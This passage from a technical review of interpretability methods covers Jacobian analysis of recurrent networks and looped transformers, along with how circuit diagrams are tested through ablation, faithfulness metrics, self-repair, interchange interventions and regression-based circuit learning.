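Averaging the Jacobian over several states is useful for finding out which connections exist at all. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares models of a simulated zebrafish brain with the simulation's known circuit. In any one state, a real connection can have a derivative near zero because the receiving neuron is close to its maximum or minimum. The researchers therefore set the external inputs to zero and average the Jacobian over 11 states. The average can reveal a connection that would be missed in a single state, but it doesn't show when the brain uses that connection.

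A separate diagram for every pattern of active units would be exact, but a network with 20 ReLU units has over a million possible patterns. *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory* (2025) reduces the number with "almost-linear" RNNs, in which researchers choose how much of the recurrence is nonlinear. With three nonlinear units, there are at most eight Jacobians, and three bits record which one applies at each step. Such a network is easy to describe, but researchers have to build it that way from the start.

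### Linearising around fixed points

In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed summarising a trained RNN with Jacobians taken at a few special states. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. To find one, they minimised

q(h) = ½‖F(h, u) − h‖²

where F is the network's update. At a fixed point, q is zero. Points where q is merely small are also useful, because the state changes slowly there. Near a fixed point h*, the network behaves approximately like a linear system:

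h(t+1) − h* ≈ J (h(t) − h*)

The eigenvalues of J determine how a small deviation from the fixed point changes over time. A deviation along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at every step and soon disappears. If the eigenvalue is 1, the deviation persists, so the network can use that direction as a memory.

In one task studied this way, the network receives two noisy signals, called motion and colour, and a context input that specifies which one to add up. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), Smith, Linderman and Sussillo found that the network stores its running total along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while deviations in other directions decay rapidly. The network has a separate set of fixed points for each context. In the motion context, the motion signal moves the state along the direction that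 stores the total, and the colour signal has almost no lasting effect. In the colour context, the roles are reversed. A folded diagram would show both signals feeding into the total, although in each context one of them has almost no lasting effect on it.

Fixed points can also be a more stable description of a network than its individual weights. According to the review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Similarly, some transformer circuits keep the same algorithm during training while different heads take over the roles.

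Smith and colleagues discuss weaknesses in the method. The search finds a collection of fixed points but doesn't determine which one to use for a given state. Researchers usually choose the nearest, which may be a poor approximation when the network is moving between fixed points. Small errors also add up over many steps, until the linear model departs from the network's real path.

They measured the linear model's error on a memory task with three channels, in which the network has to remember the last nonzero input on each. They gave the model the network's true state before every step so that errors couldn't build up. Its predictions were still off by 29% of the length of the state vector on average. On the motion and colour task, the error was 39%.

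A theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1. Perfect memory requires an eigenvalue of 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where researchers most want its guarantee. Smith and colleagues say this gap hasn't caused major problems in practice.

Some networks don't settle at fixed points. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studies RNNs that imitate a system with random jumps between hidden states. The networks' activity follows orbits, and a small group of "kick neurons" pushes it from one region to another. The jumps stopped when the researchers suppressed these neurons or the populations that pass accumulated noise to them, but not when they changed other neurons. A folded diagram with an arrow from the noise-integrating populations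 to the kick neurons would therefore predict these results correctly, but it wouldn't show when a jump happens.

### Switching between linear models

A switching linear model replaces one nonlinear system with several linear ones and a rule for choosing among them. Smith and colleagues used such a model to avoid matching states to fixed points by hand. They trained a second network, the expansion network, to choose a nearby fixed point based on the current state. The RNN's Jacobian at that point then determines the linear model's next step.

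The RNN, the linear model and the expansion network were trained together. The training rewarded the RNN and the linear model for solving the task and penalised differences between their states. It also penalised the expansion network for choosing points that weren't fixed points. The resulting linear model could run through a whole trial without corrections from the RNN. Its average error was 3.6% on the memory task and 0.9% on the motion and colour task.

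The improvement came partly from changing the network. On the memory task, the jointly trained RNN had a different arrangement of fixed points from an ordinary one, even when Smith and colleagues started joint training from an ordinary trained RNN's weights. The model may therefore describe the new network very well but the original less well. On the motion and colour task, joint training didn't change the solution much.

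The method also assumes that a series of linear approximations around fixed points can describe the network's behaviour. A network whose state is usually far from any fixed point could need a different description.

One of their results supports using a static diagram. They trained a model with this kind of RNN on recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, covering 2,296 trials and 108 kinds of reach. The linear model's eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every timestep of every trial, so a single set of influences was enough for this model, and averaging the Jacobian over time would have lost nothing. The different reaches came from different starting states rather than from changes in the connections.

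### Ablating neurons during a window of time

A single fixed circuit can also reproduce behaviour over many timesteps. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, extracted circuits from a recurrent reinforcement-learning agent. The circuits retained full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the agent's parameters, and edits to its behaviour using them succeeded 90% of the time on average. However, these results don't show which parameters store a memory and which act on it later.

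*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, introduces a method for studying how circuits in recurrent networks change over time. The researchers ablate neurons only during a chosen window of timesteps and measure the effect on the task. They also calculate the Jacobian at the states the network passes through, which shows how the neurons influence each other as the state changes.

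The three-unit network shows why it helps to have both time-windowed ablations and Jacobians. Silencing B before step 1 stops C from becoming active at that step. Silencing B between steps 1 and 2 doesn't affect C, because the negative input keeps C inactive anyway. An ablation covering both steps would show only that B matters. Ablating B in separate windows shows when it matters, and the Jacobians show that the connection from B to C has no effect at step 2.

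The Jacobians can't replace the ablations, since one neuron can strongly influence another without affecting performance on the task. Ablating a neuron over a long window makes it harder to tell when the neuron matters, but a short window may not reveal its importance if the network can recover from the disturbance.

The workshop paper describes three tests:

- **A ring attractor.** This network stores a position on a circle as a bump of activity. The method recovered the circuits that keep the bump still, move it steadily and make it jump. The researchers knew the true mechanism, so they could check the answer.
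- **A hidden Markov task.** The network has to infer the hidden state of a randomly changing system from its observations. Using only the neurons in the discovered circuits, the researchers could decode the hidden state as well as from the full network, and the circuits were robust to noise.
- **A context-dependent flip-flop.** The network has to store a value and switch it according to a context. Each neuron could only excite or only inhibit others, as most neurons in the brain do. The method found separate circuits for keeping the value, switching it and responding to the context.

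The flip-flop result is the most relevant to static diagrams. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuit, and inhibitory neurons also contributed when the stored value switched. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same, but a separate gating circuit rearranged its connections. A folded diagram might therefore be adequate for the memory circuit, but it would combine several arrangements of the gating circuit into one. However, the network learned its own solution, so there was no known mechanism to compare with the result.

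*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a later version of the work from a 2026 ICML workshop, reports that the method recovers circuits in artificial tasks "with high precision" and is more robust than choosing neurons by correlation. High precision means that most of the selected neurons belong to the true circuit, but the method may still miss some of the circuit's neurons. Neither paper's abstract gives figures, so it's hard to tell how much better the method is than a static analysis.

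### From model networks to animal brains

*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* also applies the method to RNNs that have constraints based on brain anatomy and were trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset, which comes from experiments on mice. The researchers were interested in VIP neurons, inhibitory neurons that probably increase activity in other cells by suppressing the neurons that inhibit them. Earlier recordings, cited in *Unexpected events trigger task-independent signaling in VIP and excitatory neurons*, showed that VIP activity in the visual cortex peaks when an expected image fails to appear.

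The time-resolved method showed that VIP units help the model process unexpected images and that their contribution depends on timing. Further experiments suggested that the timing of VIP activity drives the network's signal that a prediction was wrong.

The agreement with recordings is encouraging, but it doesn't independently confirm the mechanism. Ablating units in the RNN shows how the RNN works, and another network could reproduce the same activity with different connections. To test whether the mouse brain uses VIP timing this way, researchers would have to disturb VIP neurons in mice at the predicted moments.

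Calculating a Jacobian is easy in an RNN because researchers know its equations. In an animal, they have to infer it from recordings, and effects with different delays are easy to confuse. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, explain the problem with a single quantity that depends on its last two values:

x(t+1) = a₁ x(t) + a₂ x(t−1) + noise

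If the one-step effect a₁ is 0.3 and the two-step effect a₂ is 0.4, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who looks only at pairs of neighbouring values will estimate the one-step effect as 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, because that estimate includes part of the two-step effect. Kinger and colleagues avoid this by including all the intermediate timesteps in their statistical model. They used the model to draw a separate graph for each delay from recordings of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. These graphs matched the worm's anatomical wiring better than those from existing methods. But unrecorded neurons can still make a link look direct when it isn't.

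A fixed circuit can also explain context-dependent behaviour if its units are nonlinear. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* fits a small circuit to the activity of a larger RNN. The circuit's connections closely matched the corresponding structure in the RNN's weights (r = 0.89). In the circuit, a node for the motion context inhibits the nodes for colour. This predicts that weakening the inhibition would make the network respond to colour when it should be judging motion. The arrows in the circuit diagram are fixed, but they include the mechanism that switches other connections on and off, so a reader who also has the equations for the nodes can work out how effective connectivity changes.

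### Transformers that reuse their layers

An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token, so their layers raise the same question as an RNN's timesteps. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied two of them. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two layers at the start, a core of four layers that Wang and Reid ran 16 times, and two layers at the end. They compared both models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

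The looped models were unrolled so that each run of a layer counted as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68. Standard software for recording activations has one slot per physical layer, so without this change it would have kept only each layer's last run and discarded the others without warning.

Wang and Reid's main tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for ordinary transformers. It averages the Jacobian between two layers over many prompts and token positions. Wang and Reid used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and skipped the first 16 positions of each. Multiplying a state by the average Jacobian predicts the state's contribution to the later layer, and the model's output matrix turns that prediction into a list of tokens.

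The lens shows that Ouro's layers do different work on different loops. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the middle layers contained words such as "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop, and "Italy" from the second loop on. For the sum 47 + 38, the answer settled in these layers only in the fourth loop. A folded diagram would show the same layer as one box for all of these steps.

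#### Where the average cancels out

An average Jacobian is informative only if the individual Jacobians are similar. Otherwise, strong effects can cancel out, just as edge scores can when researchers add them across token positions.

Wang and Reid measured this cancellation by the size of the average matrix, scaled so that a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged scores 1. In Ouro, the average scored 1.24 across one layer but only 0.13 to 0.3 across more than one loop. Cancellation also occurs in models without loops, as the average in Qwen scored only 0.46 over 39 layers. A weak arrow between distant layers in an averaged diagram could therefore mean there is no connection, or that the connection works differently on each prompt.

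The average Jacobian still carried some specific concepts. In Qwen, it carried "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it carried "Italy" to the end of the same loop but not from the second loop to the third, even though separate checks found the concept in both loops.

Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro being trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. They think each loop converts its conclusions into a form close to the output tokens, and the next loop then works out the intermediate concepts again. An average linear map alone can't establish this, because information could cross the boundary between loops in a way that varies between prompts. But their interventions support it. To change a concept in Ouro, they had to repeat the intervention in every remaining loop, because each loop tended to restore the original content.

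#### Apparent memory in Huginn

Huginn seemed to do the opposite. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appeared by the second or third run of the core and stayed readable through all 16. A folded diagram would most obviously show this as an arrow from "Tokyo" back to itself, which a reader would take for a memory.

But Huginn also receives its encoded input again at every run. When Wang and Reid removed that input from the eighth run onwards, the answer's median rank among possible tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one run and then to around 40,000. Removing the input completely is an unusual disturbance, so it might have damaged the state in other ways. In a gentler test that avoided this problem, they replaced the input with that of a similar prompt. The model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, including those where they made the swap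 at the twelfth run.

Huginn therefore keeps recalculating "Tokyo" from the input, and its state retains the answer for only about two runs of the core. An unrolled graph would show this as an arrow from the input to each run.

The measuring tool can also create a false appearance of change over time. Each lens worked on Huginn's state only within about two runs of the layer it was aimed at. When Wang and Reid aimed lenses at only four points, concepts seemed to accumulate from run to run. With a lens for every run, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level through most of the core.

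#### When one diagram can serve every loop

Wang and Reid's results also partly support folding. They compared average Jacobians from different runs of Huginn's core over the same distance and found them almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. When they misaligned the Jacobians by one run, the similarity fell to 0.43. In Ouro, the corresponding similarity between loops was 0.885. One diagram could therefore represent the core's average effect on a state a fixed number of steps later.

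A static diagram couldn't represent a layer's effect on Ouro's final output, because that effect depended on when the layer ran rather than which weights it used. Two runs of the same physical layer were no more alike in this effect than other pairs of layers (0.676 compared with 0.711).

Runs with the same average can still do different things on individual prompts. The two versions of the three-unit network have identical average Jacobians, but only one passes a signal from A to C.

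That example also explains another of their measurements. For a single prompt, multiplying the Jacobians of two stretches of the network gives the exact Jacobian for the whole. For averages, this works only if variations in the two stretches are unrelated. Wang and Reid compared the product of two averages with the average measured directly across both stretches:

| Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
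| Ouro | 0.94–1.00 |
| Qwen | 0.69–0.95 |
| Huginn | 0.25–0.84 |

In Ouro, researchers can follow a path across the end of a loop by multiplying average effects, which gives roughly the right direction. In Huginn, the same method can give a badly wrong result, so they have to measure long paths directly. The models differ in both training and design, so researchers can't tell from these figures which feature causes the difference.

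### Rebuilding a vision transformer from two blocks

Some researchers have suggested that even transformers with different weights in every layer behave as if they repeated a few operations. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues tested this on image models in *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*. They compared activations across layers and found that the layers fell into a few consecutive phases. They then trained a substitute network with only a few distinct blocks (each an attention layer followed by an MLP layer), each run repeatedly.

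*Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that a substitute with two blocks recovered 96% of the accuracy of DINOv2 ViT-B, a widely used vision transformer, and one with three blocks recovered 98%. The later paper's abstract gives 94% for two blocks. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs in which a simple linear classifier, trained on each network's activations, correctly identified the object.

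The substitute had to match the original's activations at intermediate layers as well as its output. This rules out many shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that the original reuses a mechanism. Suppose the first layer of a network adds 2 to a number and the second doubles the result. Inputs between 0 and 1 become numbers between 2 and 3, and then between 4 and 6. A single block applied twice can reproduce both layers if it adds 2 to numbers below 2 and doubles all others. Starting from 0.5, the original and the substitute both give 2.5 and then 5. Every activation matches, even though the original's layers perform different operations and the substitute's block just contains both.

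Jacobian matching can expose some unfaithful transcoders, but it wouldn't help here because both networks have derivatives of 1 at the first step and 2 at the second.

There is some evidence that the layers within a phase are similar. In small vision transformers, Jacobs and colleagues found that the clearer the phases were, the better a substitute could match the original. They also found that randomly skipping layers during training encourages this structure. That makes sense, because a layer that often has to work without its neighbours has less chance to specialise. A more direct test would be to replace one layer of the original with another from the same phase. If the two layers perform the same operation, later activations should change very little.

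## Testing whether a connection in the diagram is real

A single repeated block can reproduce every activation of a two-step network, so agreement on ordinary runs doesn't prove that a diagram is right. Researchers learn more by disturbing the network and checking whether it reacts as the diagram predicts, although each way of doing this misses some errors.

### Sufficiency, completeness and minimality

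Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria while working on the name-completion circuit. In the formulas below, F is the average gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name, M is the full model, and C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests whether its circuit C is sufficient to reproduce the behavior of the full model M. This criterion, called faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F is the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. The gap was 0.46, compared with 3.56 for F(M), so the circuit scored 87%. The test can detect missing components but not superfluous ones, because the full model would pass it perfectly.

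Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same components. For every set K of components in the circuit, this difference should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If a model runs two parallel circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either alone is enough to produce the correct answer, a diagram of only C₁ fails this test. Removing C₁ from both the diagram and the model leaves the diagram empty, but the model still answers correctly using C₂.

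Minimality requires every component v to matter in at least one situation. There must be some set K for which this difference is large:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K is needed because a circuit can contain redundant copies. If it contains both C₁ and C₂, removing a component of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is intact but destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone. With a suitable K, removing any one head from the name-completion circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original value.

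Testing only whether a circuit is sufficient can favour the worse diagram. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the negative name movers, which are heads that push against the right answer. Its score differed from the full model's by only 0.1, a smaller gap than the complete circuit's. Removing random sets of heads quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, though a targeted search found equally large failures in both circuits.

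That search matters because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, which is too many to check. Random sampling can miss the few that reveal a problem.

None of the three criteria detects the empty path from A through B to C described earlier, because the diagram is wrong about how the edges combine.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar criteria into pass-or-fail statistical tests.

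Their equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model on a prompt. If the two are equally good, this should happen about half the time, so with Δ as the circuit's score minus the model's, the test checks whether

|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1

In the independence test, researchers ablate the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores have any statistical relation to the full model's. If they do, something relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.

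The minimality test removes one edge at a time and measures the average change in score. To judge whether a change is too small to matter, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and record the effect. They repeat this thousands of times. An edge is unnecessary if the effect of removing it is no larger than most of these recorded effects.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known algorithms. The induction and docstring circuits came from small trained transformers, and the last two came from GPT-2 small.

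| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures are the most relevant to spurious edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name-completion circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality allows other components to be removed first, so this doesn't contradict their work. A backup connection can pass Wang's test but fail Shi's because it has no effect while the main connection works. The 20% may therefore include real but redundant connections as well as spurious ones.

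A circuit fails the equivalence test if it is slightly worse than the model on every prompt, however small the difference, but passes if it is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss one.

The failing circuits still did far better than chance. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the two circuits from small transformers were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

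For name completion and greater-than, replacing the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations. Perhaps a fully ablated model computes a coherent answer to the corrupted prompt, while a partly ablated one mixes the two prompts. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead, so the damage depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

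### How the ablation changes the score

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders studied this dependence in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method.

Mean ablation and resample ablation (patching in the output from one corrupted prompt) keep whatever is constant across the prompts, while zero ablation removes it. In the name-completion task, a mean-ablated head can still indicate that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to determine that the next word should be a name.

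The choice of ablation method can determine whether an edge counts as real. For example, one compiled transformer reports what proportion of the preceding characters are "x", and one of its edges, from the input to an attention head, carries only the tokens' positions. Zero ablation deletes that information and breaks the model, so the edge seems essential. The same edge seems unnecessary under resample ablation, because the information substituted from another prompt is identical.

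Three automatic methods, all based on resampling, had failed to recover the supposedly correct circuit. They recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues removed the edges that it needs only under zero ablation. Neither circuit is wrong, but a reader needs to know whether the diagram shows how position information is supplied or assumes that it is.

They also measured how the choice of method affects the 87% score for the name-completion circuit:

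| Change in method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% when token positions are separate |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions specified by the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts in which the correct name comes second | Higher than when it comes first |

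A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a wider margin over the wrong one than the full model does, so the circuit must leave out some connections that reduce that margin. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because the edge-level test with separate positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. Franco and colleagues later found that GPT-2 small's circuits for this task differ depending on the order of the names, which fits the effect of name order seen here.

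A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging across prompts comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

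An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. For the name-completion circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the circuit can fail systematically on some kinds of harmless input.

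Miller and colleagues conclude that a test should match what the diagram specifies. If the diagram specifies edges, the test should ablate edges, because a test that keeps all of a node's outgoing connections can hide the fact that the diagram is missing some. If it specifies token positions, the test should treat those positions separately. There is no single right choice between replacing ablated activations with zeros, averages or resampled values, because it depends on what the diagram is supposed to explain.

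### Connections that seem unimportant because others compensate

An ablation can also mislead because other parts of the network can compensate for it. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads, backup heads took over. The researchers suspected that this was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. They didn't know whether the effect occurred elsewhere.

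In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation. Other researchers call the effect self-repair.

Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head adds 3 only when the first one is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 1, so a search with a threshold of 2 would delete that head's connection even though it normally adds the full 4. The search would also miss the later head, which adds nothing on ordinary runs. If a researcher finds the later head by ablating the first one and includes it in the diagram, the diagram will show a component that doesn't normally contribute.

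McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of the model's most likely token. This could reduce the measured effect of an ablation even if no backup component takes over. If a late layer always cancels half of the evidence for the leading answer, removing 2 units of evidence changes the output by only 1 unit.

A researcher can separate a component's own effect from later components' response to its removal by holding those later components at their original values during the ablation. Kamath and colleagues did something similar when they froze attention in other heads. In the example above, freezing the later head would show the full drop of 4. But freezing also blocks any real effect that passes through the frozen components. It helps to report the effect both with everything running and with later components frozen, because a small effect in the first case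 and a large one in the second suggests self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues found that, even with self-repair, an ablation usually affected only a small number of later layers, so they describe the layers as fairly loosely coupled. This supports drawing sparse diagrams. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) further study how later layers react to ablations.

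### Swapping intermediate values

Ablation shows that a component matters but not what it computes. An interchange intervention tests whether the network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher specifies which activations hold each of the algorithm's intermediate values and copies those activations from one run into another. If the proposal is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts.

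One example is the small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). On the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, d = −1, the first XOR is false and the second is true, so the answer is false. A second input has a = 1 and b = −1, which makes the first XOR true. Neurons e and f represent the first XOR, so the researcher copies their values from the run on the second input into the run on the first input.

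According to the two-step algorithm, the answer should become true. In the network, e is now 1 and g is still 1, so the output neuron computes

i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1

and the answer is indeed true. The cross-layer transcoder's diagram has no arrows from e and f to i, so it predicts that nothing will change. A single swap therefore distinguishes two diagrams that agree on all 16 ordinary inputs.

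Researchers summarise many such swaps as interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 when the network always gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This measure comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a valid summary of a detailed one. The theory requires that running the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues set out the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in 2025, and Bayat Makou and colleagues say it describes activation patching and path patching in the same causal terms.

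Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests predictions that a change inside the network will have no effect. For example, if a node supposedly detects only whether a number is even, replacing its activation for one even number with its activation for another should change nothing. The method can also test each path through the network separately, so it could show that the path from A to C is empty. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider this impractical in many cases.

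Interchange interventions can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap may change the output as predicted by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. To help rule this out, researchers can check whether the same activations vary and have an effect during ordinary runs.

### When several explanations pass

Even an explanation with perfect scores may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check almost every possible explanation.

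Their main example is a network that computes the XOR of two inputs, a and b, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that the inputs aren't both true. Another is to check for "a but not b" and "b but not a", then combine the results.

The researchers first searched for circuits by deleting every possible combination of nodes and edges, and kept the 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

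One study started with two algorithms for computing XOR and searched a network for groups of neurons that might hold their intermediate values. It found 159 assignments of values to neurons that had perfect interchange scores, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore didn't identify the algorithm or its place in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

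These counts overstate the problem for a careful study of a language model. The 85 circuits only had to be sufficient, and some may differ by a harmless extra edge or be parallel copies that the network uses together. A completeness test would reject some of them. With only four possible inputs, it's also easy to find labels that fit a neuron. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test.

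Méloux and colleagues accept that large models could be different, but argue that someone would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that repeated searches for one task in pretrained language models returned different circuits that worked equally well.

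A second paper by Méloux and colleagues, which Bayat Makou and colleagues cite, found that gradient-based attribution scores also differ a great deal between inputs. A researcher who averages these scores over a modest sample could therefore get a different ranking, and a different diagram, from another sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

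Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. When Makelov and colleagues raised the problem of dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

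That reply works if the aim is to steer a model, but it doesn't settle whether a particular arrow is real. Two diagrams that predict the same output may predict different effects from changing an intermediate value, and a researcher who wants to edit that value needs the diagram that predicts the effect correctly. If both predict the same results for every possible intervention, no experiment can distinguish them, and the choice matters much less.

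Méloux and colleagues consider several ways to narrow down the competing explanations. In their experiments, choosing the simplest still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation that differs in other ways. They see more promise in applying causal abstraction fully. Interchange accuracy checks only the activations that the researcher assigned to a variable, but the full theory also requires accounting for everything left out.

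### Perturbing attribution graphs

Attribution graphs give numerical predictions of how one feature affects another, which researchers can check by ablating features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and measured effects. For typical data, a correlation of this size means that the graph correctly orders two randomly chosen effects about three times out of four. The graph is a good guide to what to test first, but many of its arrows will be too strong or too weak.

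Another test was to change features and compare the resulting changes in the replacement model with those in the original. One layer after the intervention, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the direction predicted by the replacement model accounted for about 64% of the squared length of the real change (0.8² = 0.64). The predictions became less accurate in later layers because the errors compounded.

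This is a serious problem for long paths, which can be unreliable even when each edge looks reasonable. If the similarity fell by the same factor at every step, it would be 0.51 after three steps and 0.21 after seven, the length of the Copenhagen chain in the per-layer graph. This is only a rough illustration, since the real rate may differ and a step in a graph can span several layers.

A researcher should test a long path as a whole by changing the first feature and measuring the last one in the original model. Measuring the features in between shows where the diagram's prediction fails. To check that the effect follows the path in the diagram, the researcher can block one of the intermediate features, as Hanna and Ameisen did for the path from "accountant" to "an". When two MLP layers appear to form consecutive steps, cutting only the connection between them tests whether the second depends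 on the first. In a recurrent network, the researcher also has to ablate during the right timesteps.

Cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths, so these errors have fewer chances to build up, provided the paths don't skip real steps. The tests held attention fixed, so the figures also leave out any errors from changes in attention.

### Learning connections without interventions

Interventions become expensive when the nodes are tens of thousands of features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced CircuitLasso, which estimates the connections from recorded activations alone. It predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones and chooses the weights A that minimise

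‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where X contains the recorded activations. The first term is the prediction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and the connections that remain form the circuit.

Correlation between two components doesn't normally show which one affects the other. In a transformer, the order of computation determines the direction, so the method allows connections only from earlier components to later ones. This rules out backward arrows, but not arrows between components that are correlated only because something else affects both.

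Suppose z affects both x, in layer 3, and y, in layer 5. Let x = z + noise and y = 2z, where z and the noise are independent and each have variance 1. If the data include z, the regression can predict y from z alone and give x a weight of zero. If the data omit z, the regression gives x a weight of 1, so the diagram includes an arrow from x to y even though changing x in the network would have no effect on y.

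Missing causes are common in practice. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the residual stream contains contributions that their model omits, and that sparse autoencoders don't capture everything in the activations. They argue that the penalty on weights still makes the circuit a conservative map of the strongest dependencies. But the penalty removes weak connections, and a missing common cause can produce strong ones.

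Yin and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 small connects a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". They call the connection spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. Their method also averages each feature over all the tokens in a sentence before looking for connections, so a feature active on "hungry" and one active on "himself" can seem related even if no information passes between the two words. Keeping token positions separate would remove some of these false connections, but not those between features that share a cause at the same position.

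A linear method can also miss real connections. If a component computes the XOR of two inputs that are each true half the time, its output has no correlation with either input on its own, so both weights are zero. Yin and colleagues tested a nonlinear version, which took much more computation and found almost the same circuits. This suggests that such cases were rare in their tests.

Interventions avoid the problem of common causes because the researcher sets x directly, whatever the value of z. Regression can quickly reduce millions of possible connections to a short list, and an intervention such as patching can then test each one.

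### Benchmarks for finding circuits

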